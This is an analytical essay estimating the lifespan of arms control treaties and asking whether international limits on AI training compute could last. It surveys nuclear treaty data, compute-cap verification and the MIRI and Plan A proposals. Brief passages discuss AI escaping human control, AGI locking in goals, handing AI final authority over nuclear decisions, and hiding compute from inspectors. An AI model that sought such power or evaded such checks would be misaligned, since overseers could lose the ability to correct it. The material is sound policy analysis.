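| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | 9 November 1992 | Russia withdrew on 7 November 2023 | 31.0 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 29 April 1997 | In force | 29.6 |
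| Open Skies | 1 January 2002 | United States withdrew on 22 November 2020 | 18.9 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 16 January 2016 | United States withdrew on 8 May 2018 | 2.3 |

The starting dates of the three oldest treaties come from SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm. The date of the American exit from Open Skies comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025).

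Here an agreement counts as lapsed once Russia or the United States has left it. With the original four treaties, that makes six lapses in about 402 treaty-years, or 1.5 per cent a year, with an interval of 0.5 to 3.2 per cent. The median life rises to about 46 years, and an agreement has a 47 per cent chance of lasting 50 years and a 23 per cent chance of lasting a century. Adding the Washington Naval Treaty, which lapsed after 13.4 years, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force for 51.7 years, leaves the rate at 1.5 per cent.

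The estimate depends heavily on which agreements count as treaties and which count as lapsed. Open Skies remains legally in force among its other members, and Lippert lists the conventional forces treaty as suspended. The Iran deal was a political agreement, not a treaty, and its negotiators chose that form to avoid ratification by the US Senate, according to *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026). Counting the first two as still in force and excluding the Iran deal leaves three lapses in about 409 treaty-years. The lapse rate then falls to 0.7 per cent a year, and the chance of a treaty lasting 50 years rises to 69 per cent.

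That stricter legal count seems too generous. A limit on conventional forces in Europe that no longer binds Russia has lost most of its purpose, whatever its formal status. Excluding the Iran deal is easier to defend, but that change alone lowers the rate only to about 1.2 per cent.

A more serious difficulty is that several of the treaties that lasted required little of the strongest countries. Governments had few military plans for Antarctica. The Partial Test Ban Treaty stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but both could continue underground. Strict withdrawal terms do not explain why these treaties lasted. A party can withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty on one year's notice without giving a reason, as SIPRI records, yet the treaty has been in force for 59 years.

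The Chemical Weapons Convention is harder for sceptics of arms control to explain. Russia and the United States had the world's largest stocks of the weapons it banned, and it has lasted nearly 30 years. A narrower reference class might include only treaties that limited important weapons held by those two countries: the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty, New START, the conventional forces treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Four of the five have lapsed in about 137 treaty-years, which gives a lapse rate of 2.9 per cent a year and a 23 per cent chance of lasting 50 years.

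This is probably the most relevant class for limits that must bind the leading powers. But anyone choosing it already knows how its five cases turned out, and someone with a different argument could include different cases.

### What larger studies add

Larger samples reduce the statistical uncertainty, but they include agreements that are less like arms control. Nyarko tested whether treaties, which need the US Senate's consent, last longer than executive agreements, which do not. For otherwise similar agreements, the estimated chance of ending during the study period was about 15 per cent for a treaty and 50 per cent for an executive agreement. Assuming a constant rate over roughly thirty years, those figures imply annual failure rates of about 0.5 and 2.3 per cent.

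Nyarko's explanation is that winning Senate approval takes a lot of political effort, so presidents tend to seek it only for promises they intend to keep. This might be true of American agreements in general, but the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START all had Senate approval and ended much sooner than a rate of 0.5 per cent a year would suggest. The treaties in Nyarko's data cover subjects such as extradition and taxation, where the parties are usually not military rivals. Only 1 per cent of the defence agreements in the data were treaties, so the low rate is weak evidence about arms control.

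Military alliances are closer in one respect, because they also involve promises about security. Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, followed 304 two-party alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. They counted an alliance separately after a major renegotiation, and sorted the cases by how they ended:

| How the alliance ended | Number |
|---|---|
| A member violated or abandoned it | 105 |
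| The members renegotiated its main obligations | 75 |
| It reached its scheduled end | 47 |
| A member lost its independence | 33 |
| Still running in 2001, or replaced with the same main obligations | 44 |

The 260 alliances in the first four rows lasted 9.3 years on average, or about 2,400 years in total. Dividing the 105 violations by that total gives a little over 4 per cent a year. The true rate must be lower, because the calculation leaves out the years of the 44 remaining alliances. The estimate is still close to the rate for the three bilateral arms treaties. This may be a coincidence, since allies want to help each other against someone else, while rivals in an arms treaty mainly want to restrain each other.

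The study's comparisons between alliances are more useful. The risk of violation was 62 per cent lower when the agreement also covered non-military matters such as trade, perhaps because a government that broke it would lose more. Alliances with extensive peacetime military coordination were more likely to end in violation, which Leeds and Savun had not expected and could not fully explain.

Researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden have a database of 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021. The published analyses do not give the agreements' lifetimes, so they cannot provide a better failure rate. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, used the database to study oversight and found that nearly 40 per cent of the agreements had none. They argue that such agreements have nothing to slow their collapse. That is plausible,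 but without lifetimes the finding does not show that agreements with inspectors last longer, and Budlong's smaller dataset suggested the opposite.

Lippert lists 29 agreements on conventional arms in Europe since 1919. Ten are in force and sixteen are no longer valid. One of the other three is suspended, one has been replaced, and one never took effect. Most of the agreements have therefore ended, but the list does not give the dates needed to calculate the rate at which they ended. It also counts the many peace treaties after each world war as a single case.

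### Which endings count as failures

New START expired in 2026 after fifteen years, the longest its text allowed. Counting that expiry as a lapse treats it like the American withdrawals from the ABM and INF treaties. If New START is instead treated as right-censored in 2026, two lapses remain in 133 treaty-years. The failure rate then falls from 2.3 to 1.5 per cent a year, and the chance of a treaty lasting 50 years rises to 47 per cent.

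Leeds and Savun treat scheduled endings this way in their study of why governments end alliances early. That suits their question, since a government that waits for the end date has kept its promise. For a permanent regime, it matters more whether the limits continue. New START's limits stopped being binding in February 2026 with nothing to replace them, so it should count as a lapse here. The lower figure is better for estimating how often a government withdraws from a treaty before its term ends.

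Replacement raises a similar problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI, gives the example of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947. In 1994 a new agreement replaced it, kept its rules and created the World Trade Organization to administer them, so its main commitments continued after the old agreement formally ended.

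The choice of which endings to count as failures makes a large difference for nuclear treaties too. Washington and Moscow brought six major agreements on missiles and missile defences into force from 1972 onwards: the three bilateral treaties already counted, the SALT I Interim Agreement, START I and the Moscow Treaty. They were in force for a total of about 104 years. If all six endings count as failures, the failure rate is 5.8 per cent a year. New START directly replaced the Moscow Treaty, and leaving out that ending reduces the rate to 4.8 per cent. Leaving out the endings of START I and SALT I as well reduces it to 2.9 per cent.

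The limits in START I and SALT I were not legally binding in the gap after each agreement expired, which is a reason to include both. There is also a reasonable case for leaving them out, since START I's successor took effect fourteen months later and both governments kept observing SALT I's limits.

It is also hard to identify treaties that ended because they had succeeded. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined agreements on nuclear weapons, naval forces, biological weapons and the environment. None of them included conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose, so governments can disagree about whether an ending is a success. The United States said in 2001 that the ABM Treaty belonged to a rivalry that was over. On that view, the treaty ended closer to success than failure, but Russia wanted to keep it.

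### How the choice of cases affects the rate

The estimate began with the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START, which were already known to have ended. These treaties are famous partly because their endings were controversial, so starting with them probably makes the estimated rate at which treaties end too high, even if every date is correct. The lower rate for the wider set of treaties is consistent with this bias.

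The bias is smaller than the comparison with marriages suggests, because there are few other treaties of this kind. Washington and Moscow have made only a handful of binding treaties limiting their nuclear forces, and none is still in force. A larger sample of bilateral nuclear treaties would therefore include more endings, though some of those treaties ended because new ones replaced them.

The odds also look too good because they count only from a treaty's entry into force, which omits agreements that never got that far, such as SALT II, START II and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. A 1925 convention on the arms trade never took effect either. It needed 14 ratifications and received 16, according to SIPRI, but many governments had made theirs conditional on ratification by others.

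Andersson Sundén and colleagues used the Uppsala database to test whether features such as strict verification requirements explain why states sign agreements but do not ratify them, and found no significant relationship. They suspect that domestic politics matters more, but acknowledge that their data cannot show this. The survival figures apply only to treaties that have entered into force. If a proposed treaty had a 50 per cent chance of taking effect and then a 32 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, the overall chance would be 16 per cent.

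### Treaties that fail together

The interval of 0.5 to 6.6 per cent assumes that the lapses were independent, but several had causes in common. Four of the six lapses in the wider set were American withdrawals, and three of those took effect within 31 months of each other under President Trump. If those three, from the Iran deal, the INF Treaty and Open Skies, count as one decision, the rate for the wider set falls from 1.5 to 1.0 per cent. That probably goes too far, because the agreements had different histories and Russia had broken the INF Treaty. But the three withdrawals were not fully independent either, so the interval is too narrow.

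Agreements also tend to start around the same time. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. In Lippert's study of Europe, governments signed 29 agreements in periods when they were optimistic about the international order and only 8 in pessimistic periods, although the pessimistic periods lasted about twice as long. It is easier to judge in hindsight which periods were optimistic, but the difference is large. Treaties signed in the same optimistic years may all come under strain when relations worsen.

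If a plan relies on several treaties as backups for one another, it matters whether the same events would end them all. Suppose there are three treaties, each with a 32 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one survives is 69 per cent. If the same crisis would end all three, the chance remains 32 per cent.

### A rate that may change with time

The survival formula assumes that a treaty is as likely to lapse in its fortieth year as in its first. There are good reasons to doubt this, some suggesting that the risk rises as a treaty ages and others that it falls.

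Older treaties may be less likely to fail, on average, because the weaker ones have already lapsed. Suppose half of all new treaties have a failure rate of 1 per cent a year and the other half 6 per cent. The average rate starts at 3.5 per cent, but after 30 years most of the weaker treaties have lapsed and the average among those that remain is 1.9 per cent, even though no individual treaty has become safer. A very long-lived treaty such as the NPT is therefore likely to be one of the stronger kind, but its record is little reason to expect a new treaty to last, because the new one might be one of the weaker kind.

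But the conditions that led governments to sign a treaty can disappear. Leeds and Savun found that alliances were 88 per cent more likely to end early, at any given time, once a member's share of international power had changed by more than a tenth since signing. A significant change in a member's political institutions raised the risk by 53 per cent. If arms treaties responded similarly to a shift in power, an annual failure rate of 2.3 per cent would rise to about 4.3 per cent, and the median remaining life would fall from 31 to 16 years. Arms treaties may respond differently, but Russia's decline before the end of the ABM Treaty, and its recovery before it broke the INF Treaty, suggest that shifts in power affect them too.

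The original four treaties do not show which effect is stronger. None of them lapsed in its first 14 years, but that is only weak evidence that young treaties are safe, because there would be a 28 per cent chance of it even at a constant rate of 2.3 per cent a year. And the United States left the Iran deal after little more than two years.

The assumption of a constant rate matters most for the longest forecasts. The oldest agreement counted here, the Antarctic Treaty, has been in force for about 65 years, so the figures for a century assume that the same rate holds well beyond the data. Some other military limits have lasted a century. Lippert lists the Svalbard Treaty of 1920 and the Åland Convention of 1921 as still in force. Both restrict military use of small groups of islands in northern Europe, a much smaller sacrifice for the major powers than giving up an important weapon.

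## Whether the nuclear record applies to limits on AI

The failure rates estimated from past treaties come mostly from limits on weapons that governments own and guard. An AI limit would restrict a commercial technology that private companies are improving quickly. Some of these differences would probably make an AI limit fail sooner than a nuclear treaty, while others could help it last.

### Scholars who reject the comparison

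Many scholars think nuclear weapons are a poor guide to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and collects the main objections to doing so. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. AI is also harder to detect, its progress is fast and difficult to predict, and private companies do much of the research. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, accepts arms control as a model for writing rules, but argues that "as an enforcement mechanism, the analogy collapses".

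Other critics include experts who see little hard evidence that AI threatens human existence, as McNamara (2024) describes in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*. They think the nuclear parallel distracts from more realistic problems, such as the failure of AI that runs national infrastructure. If they are right, there is less reason to want a permanent limit.

Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ a great deal, because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is a good reason to study the history, but not to apply a nuclear failure rate to AI unchanged. Rejecting the comparison altogether would not help the case for permanent limits, since it would also rule out the NPT as evidence that a limit can last.

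### Better algorithms

The INF Treaty's range limits meant much the same in 2019 as in 1988, but a fixed compute limit becomes weaker every year because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable AI with less computing power.

Nobody knows exactly how fast this happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found an improvement of roughly 2 to 6 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a higher rate, 16 to 60 times a year, among models from 2023 to 2025. Its publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

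Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^24 operations, and the smallest run that could produce a dangerous system would currently take 10^27, a thousand times more. If algorithms become *g* times more efficient each year, the cap stops preventing dangerous runs after

t = log(1,000) ÷ log(g) years

| Improvement per year | Years until a permitted run could be dangerous |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 10.0 |
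| 3 times | 6.3 |
| 10 times | 3.0 |
| 50 times | 1.8 |

The thousandfold margin is only an assumption, but a larger one would not help much. If the margin shrank tenfold each year, a thousandfold margin would last three years and a millionfold margin only six. A treaty with the 2.3 per cent annual failure rate of the four nuclear treaties would have a 93 per cent chance of still being in force after three years, so the cap could easily stop working long before the treaty lapsed.

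The parties could keep lowering the cap. With progress of 10 times a year, they would have to lower it from 10^24 to 10^21 operations within three years to keep the same margin. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a common type of AI chip, could perform 10^22 operations in about a week. At that speed, one chip could perform 10^21 in about eleven days, so inspectors would have to look for individual chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that compute limits would probably become infeasible if progress continued until one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous system.

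Lowering the cap would also be politically difficult. Russia refused to amend the ABM Treaty when the United States wanted looser limits, and a country with advanced AI might refuse tighter ones. A technical body with authority to change the cap would help because it could act without a treaty amendment, as the IAEA did when it improved its inspections under the NPT.

A cap on training also leaves developers other ways to make AI more capable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they can give a finished model more computing power when it answers, or fine-tune it, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used for the original training. Developers could turn to these methods as navies turned to heavy cruisers after the Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships.

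However, algorithms might improve more slowly under a treaty than they do now. The MIRI estimate measures how quickly developers match abilities that other models already have. Some developers do this through distillation, training a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives an early example in which the smaller model kept 97 per cent of the larger one's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. If nobody could train more powerful models, there would be no new ones to distil. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) adds that researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so restricting it may slow their work.

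Efficiency gains also seem to be smaller in small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that the gain for runs of 10^16 operations might have been only 20-fold over ten years, less than hardware improved in that time. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that efficiency in runs of 10^18 operations doubled about every 13 months, compared with every 8 months in an older estimate that ignored scale.

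Those runs are far smaller than a cap of 10^24 operations would allow. For runs of 10^23, Epoch AI says the same experiments imply a 2.23-fold improvement each year. At that rate, the thousandfold margin would last eight to nine years. This estimate is shaky because it extrapolates from experiments that used at most 10^18 operations.

Slower progress could therefore make a ten-year limit much more realistic, but a permanent one would require progress to nearly stop. Even if efficiency only doubled each year, it would improve about a quadrillion-fold in 50 years. Progress would surely level off before then, but nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would still need at that point. Improving efficiency shortens the life of a limit more than any other difference between AI and nuclear weapons.

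### Commercial value and private developers

Nuclear weapons cost governments a lot of money and earn them almost nothing. AI is a commercial product, and McNamara expects advanced systems to improve medical treatment and green technology. If a limit held for decades, governments might have to give up a growing number of benefits, including some their voters wanted.

Commercial value can also help a treaty last. The NPT offers its members civilian nuclear technology, and an AI agreement could offer access to chips and existing AI systems. The bargain would be harder to maintain for AI, though, because a power station is clearly different from a bomb, whereas a better commercial model may be a step towards the system the treaty forbids. On balance, AI's commercial value probably makes a treaty more likely to lapse.

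The role of private companies is less clear. McNamara notes that the American government has less control over AI developers than over its nuclear weapons, and that financial interests may distort the debate about safety. A company might also break the limit without its government knowing, which would put the country in breach of a treaty its leaders meant to keep.

Governments can force AI companies to stop. According to an article from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the US Commerce Department made the AI developer Anthropic suspend its most capable models in June 2026. The article cites this as a sign that such orders achieve little, since Anthropic said rival systems could reproduce the vulnerability in question. A treaty that covered every major developer would avoid much of that problem. Private development still seems likely to shorten a treaty's life somewhat, mainly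 because companies would lobby for looser limits.

### Inspecting software

An inspector can measure a missile but cannot tell by looking at a data centre whether its chips are training a forbidden system or answering customers' questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes several ways to find out.

In one method, a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do. Inspectors rerun a sample of the recorded work to check that the register is accurate, then work out whether the chips had enough unexplained time for a forbidden training run. However, both governments would have to trust the computers that reran the work, and those computers might reveal commercial or military secrets.

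A simpler method limits the connections between chips. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. The slow link could carry text to customers, but not the much larger flow of data needed to train one system across many groups. Inspectors would need access to the building but not the code. This would ease the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, in which inspections reveal so much that a government would rather have no agreement.

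Hatz describes a study of the INF Treaty that argues negotiators should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. The dispute over American launchers in Romania supports this. Hatz also reports the researcher Mauricio Baker's view that AI verification could become no harder than nuclear verification if governments focused on chips and prepared the methods early. That may be right, but Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the methods still needed years of research.

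Weak verification would shorten the time an AI treaty worked, though it would not necessarily make the treaty lapse sooner. The Biological Weapons Convention has lasted more than 51 years without inspectors. Suppose an AI treaty has a 2.3 per cent chance of lapsing each year. If there is also a separate 5 per cent annual rate at which someone secretly defeats the limit, the chance that the limit works for ten years falls from 80 to 48 per cent.

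### Counting chips

A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. This makes the chips much easier to track than the ingredients of biological weapons. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory, because inspectors may fail to find secret data centres and developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites.

This advantage weakens as the cap falls. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that at lower caps, enforcement is most likely to fail in the search for hidden computing capacity, because current methods struggle to detect small facilities. Ordinary computers could also become a problem, though probably not soon. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* estimates that at current growth rates, the computing power of consumer hardware will not double until the mid-2030s.

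The supply of chips may also become less concentrated. After the United States restricted exports to China, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC began making advanced chips for Huawei within a year, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs. China would have less reason to get around a treaty it had agreed to than restrictions imposed on it, but the new factories would still make breakout easier if it later left the treaty.

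Counting chips also cannot stop anyone who obtains a finished model from copying it. Hatz notes that nuclear weapons have no direct equivalent of this risk. Unlike a stolen bomb, a stolen model gives a country as many working copies as its chips can run.

The visibility of chips should help an AI limit most in its early years. The limit might be fairly reliable then but become much weaker as training needs fewer chips, which makes the assumption of a constant failure rate especially doubtful.

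### AI that helps to enforce the limit

AI could make an agreement easier to monitor. Scher and Thiergart suggest that two governments might both trust an AI system to examine each other's models and report only whether each government complied, without revealing secrets to human inspectors. They also suggest designing AI systems that refuse to help anyone violate an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones.

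*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could allow an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer. AGI means AI that can do the intellectual work people do. The institution could store an exact statement of its goals and correct any errors in the copies. When human officials retire, their successors may want something else, but AGI systems could keep pursuing the original goals. The institution would also need enough power to defend itself against outsiders.

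If AGI could enforce a limit on AI, past treaties would be a poor guide to how long the limit could last, because none had comparable enforcement. But people would have to be able to trust that AGI with enormous power, and the limit is meant to give them time to learn how to build such a system. By the time they could build one, they might be ready to end the limit anyway, or they might have created a permanent regime with a much greater risk of tyranny. The possibility of AGI enforcement is therefore little reason to expect a limit to last longer in its first decades.

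Weaker AI could still help inspectors, for instance by sorting through satellite images and shipping records. It could also help cheaters hide, and it is hard to say which side would gain more.

### Fear of a shared catastrophe

A government might keep an AI treaty because it feared that any superintelligence it built would destroy its own country too. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* calls for a worldwide treaty on the grounds that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. Governments do not have this reason to keep an ordinary arms treaty, because a new missile does not normally endanger the country that builds it.

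In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state's temptation to cheat depends on what it expects to gain by arming in secret. Leaders who believe that a superintelligence would kill their own people have nothing to gain by cheating. But if they believe they could control it, the gain might be enormous, and even a strong inspection system might not deter them.

Governments do not currently share that fear. Hatz cites several authors who contrast today's disagreement about AI with the reaction to the atomic bombing of Hiroshima in 1945. Even then, fear was not enough to produce an agreement on international control. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, and the Soviet Union rejected it. According to one explanation Hatz reports, Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. On the same account,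 the NPT became possible only after the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

Fear could also fade while a treaty was in force. A successful limit would prevent the accidents that might keep people worried. Progress on alignment could make leaders more confident that they could control a superintelligence, and so more tempted to build one first. Shared fear could be the strongest reason for an AI treaty to outlast a nuclear one, but counting on that fear to last a century would be risky.

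### What a lapse would cost

No nuclear war has followed the end of the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty or New START. But three cases are weak evidence that ending such treaties is safe, and New START ended only ten months ago. Even if each ending had carried a 50 per cent chance of war, there would have been about a one in eight chance of no war after any of them.

Deterrence did not depend on the treaties, which is a better reason for reassurance. The United States and Russia could still retaliate after an attack, so neither could expect to gain by starting a nuclear war. They also had time to respond to a buildup, since large increases in deployed warheads take months or years. If an arms race began, they could negotiate new limits, as they did after the gap in strategic limits during the 1980s.

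If a treaty limiting AI lapsed, a government or company might take a step that nobody could reverse. If it built a superintelligence that it could not control, there might be no opportunity to negotiate another treaty. If it could control the system, it might gain so much power that other countries could no longer make it accept limits. A lapse would be less dangerous if nobody was close to building such a system, but later lapses would tend to be more dangerous because algorithms would have improved.

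Some kind of deterrence might remain after a treaty lapsed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any country that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. This could make a lapse much less dangerous if the rivals found the project in time. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which can come after an attack, sabotage has to come before the project succeeds. If the treaty had failed because training no longer needed large, visible data centres, rivals might also be unable to find the project in time to sabotage it.

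Sabotage could also start a war. Hatz describes another proposal, in which countries deter attacks on their AI infrastructure by threatening to retaliate. The two proposals conflict, because a country that feared retaliation would be less willing to sabotage a rival's project.

An agreement's design can also make a lapse more dangerous. Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China from the AI Futures Project, would hold back AI software while both countries built more computing capacity. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal broke down, the extra capacity would greatly speed up an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Plan A would address this by destroying the computing capacity added since the deal, partly with kill switches that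 the rival country controls. The switches would help only if they still worked after a government had decided to leave and had perhaps spent months trying to disable them.

### Doubts among treaty supporters

Many people who want an AI treaty do not expect it to be permanent. In January 2026, a week before New START expired, a critic argued in an online discussion that supporters wrongly treat nuclear arms control as a solved problem, when the weapons are still dangerous and the treaties were breaking down. The critic said a limit on AI would not solve the problem for good either, because better algorithms and chips would eventually allow rogue states or individuals to train dangerous systems in secret. Preventing that might require mass surveillance.

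The supporters who replied largely agreed that a limit would be unstable. One said that people who want a treaty understand that it must lead to something more durable, probably involving trustworthy AI, although they disagree about the details. Another did not know anyone who considered an international ban or slowdown a permanent solution. The critic answered that the public message is different, because campaigners call for an end to large training runs but rarely to research on algorithms.

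The concession came from a few people in an online discussion, who cannot speak for everyone who supports a treaty, but it matters because they had a reason to defend such limits. One participant, however, doubted that AI was harder to control than nuclear weapons, because AI depends on chips from a small number of factories. That argument is strong, but it applies mainly to the first years of a treaty.

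Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, discussing a halt lasting up to 30 years, said that his group had run a number of wargames of this kind of regime and that it often broke down. He added that negotiators could make leaving harder, and he strongly supported doing so.

In his statement, Larsen did not say how many games were played, who played them, what the rules were, how often the regime collapsed or why. Another participant asked how the regimes had broken down. Without those details, nobody can calculate a failure rate from the result or check whether the design of the games made collapse likely. Larsen was also explaining why he preferred Plan A to a longer halt, and the result supports his argument. The result is still worth taking seriously, because his own plan depends on an agreement between the United States and China and would face some of the same pressures.

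## What proposals for AI agreements assume about their own lifespan

No binding international agreement in force in December 2026 limits the computing power used to train AI or bans building a superintelligence. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit what AI systems can do. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the largest models but does not stop them from training larger ones. Finke wrote in June that work towards an international limit was still at a very early stage. He notes that at the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible.

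Several groups have nevertheless drafted plans in some detail. Depending on the plan, the limits would have to hold for five years to several decades.

### MIRI's ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

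Article XV of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft gives the treaty unlimited duration. A supreme-interests clause lets a state withdraw with twelve months' notice, twice what the ABM and INF treaties required. During that year, the state would have to help the treaty's agency certify that the state could not train or deploy dangerous AI after leaving. It would hand over its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, or disable them permanently under the agency's supervision. Even after withdrawing, it would face what the draft calls Protective Actions if credible evidence showed that it was working towards superintelligence.

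A government could therefore leave the treaty's institutions but not its ban. A government that had lost trust in the inspectors but did not want superintelligence might accept these terms. One leaving to build superintelligence would be unlikely to surrender its chips first, but its refusal would reveal its intention, and other governments might have time to respond before the notice period ended. One of the people behind the draft has said that governments would negotiate the withdrawal terms heavily, and has little confidence in the details. Another participant in the discussion warned that governments less worried about AI could see such terms as a power grab.

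MIRI researchers published a fuller version in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement would be run by an executive council, with only the United States and China as members at first. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and restrict research that would advance AI towards superintelligence. The researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before developers elsewhere caught up, and that a deal with China might gain a couple of years, so they want nearly every country to join. The halt would continue until developers could proceed safely, which might take decades.

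Finke's conditions for ending the halt include a consensus that alignment methods work, strong controls on misuse and on the spread of AI, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. That project would replace the halt with another international regime, which would also have to last.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect a ban to be permanent. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they write that researchers would eventually find much more efficient ways to create AI, or a rogue actor would get round the rules. They think keeping humanity at its present level of technology forever would probably require "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities", and would be a poor choice even if it didn't, because they want humanity's descendants to build a flourishing civilisation among the stars. Their preferred way out of the ban is to use biotechnology to make some people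 far more intelligent, so that those people could solve alignment at the first attempt.

That exit could take a long time. If scientists needed 15 years to develop a safe way of altering embryos, and the first children needed another 25 to become researchers, the ban would have to hold for 40 years. Enhancing adults would be quicker, but at least one researcher who wants to do it expects it to be much harder. In a reply to comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, someone who co-wrote a rival plan asked what would happen if the enhanced people raced to build superintelligence faster. Even if most of them didn't want to, a few could be enough to build it.

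### A decade under Plan A

That rival plan is Plan A, the project's proposed agreement between the United States and China. In its scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They stop AI development for about six months in 2029 while they install monitoring equipment, then let it continue at a controlled pace. They stop it again later in the 2030s, when AI systems match top human experts. Large numbers of these systems then work on alignment under close supervision.

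In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, explains why it doesn't go more slowly. His main reason is that the agreement would probably collapse, and he cites the fate of START I, New START and the Iran nuclear deal. He also worries that inspectors might miss 1.5 per cent of a country's chips, which a secret project could use to gain a decisive advantage after more than a decade. He adds that better chips and algorithms would meanwhile make dangerous training runs easier to hide, and that people would remain exposed to pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that advanced AI might help prevent. He concludes that governments should get what they want from the agreement "within a decade or two".

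Plan A ends with governments giving AI systems the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while people continue to make ordinary policy. This happens once researchers are very confident that the systems are aligned, perhaps around 2040. Alexander thinks the world could then wait until 2100 for superintelligence if the AI systems advised it.

Restraint would then no longer depend on rival governments choosing it every year. But those governments would have to trust AI with more power than any arms treaty has taken from a state. If they were wrong about the AI's alignment, they might be unable to take that power back.

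The 2040 date is a hope rather than a deadline. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says he is not sure a decade would be enough. He thinks human researchers working alone would probably need longer, but a billion fast and trustworthy AI researchers might finish in a few years. If they did not, the plan would allow the pause to continue indefinitely, so Plan A could become a permanent regime even though no one designed it as one.

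Under the plan, each country would regulate its own companies and publish what its research data centres were doing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for giving plenty of detail on monitoring and deterrence but no procedures for making decisions. Kokotajlo expects governments to bargain and threaten case by case, at least at first. That may be realistic about great powers, but it would give them many occasions to quarrel. A breakdown of the deal is his second-biggest worry about the plan, after regulators approving dangerous AI by mistake.

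### Five years and then a decision

Finke proposes the shortest agreement, a five-year cap on training compute that he assumes China and the members of NATO would sign. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

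Finke's proposed agreement would let a member withdraw on four months' notice by citing extraordinary events. He chose this period by imagining that a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips to match the permitted training runs and started building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, and he cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty as one reason. That treaty is a weak precedent, because Japan could end it without citing any extraordinary event.

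The five-year decision is the weakest part of the plan. If the agreement ends unless its members agree to extend it, any member that wants it to end has a strong bargaining position. The NPT's drafters avoided this problem by letting a majority extend the treaty for everyone. As a partial remedy, Finke suggests letting a chosen group of members approve the next phase. He also warns that with any fixed time limit, developers who expected the limits to end could use the last years to prepare for a rush, and lobbyists could organise around the end date.

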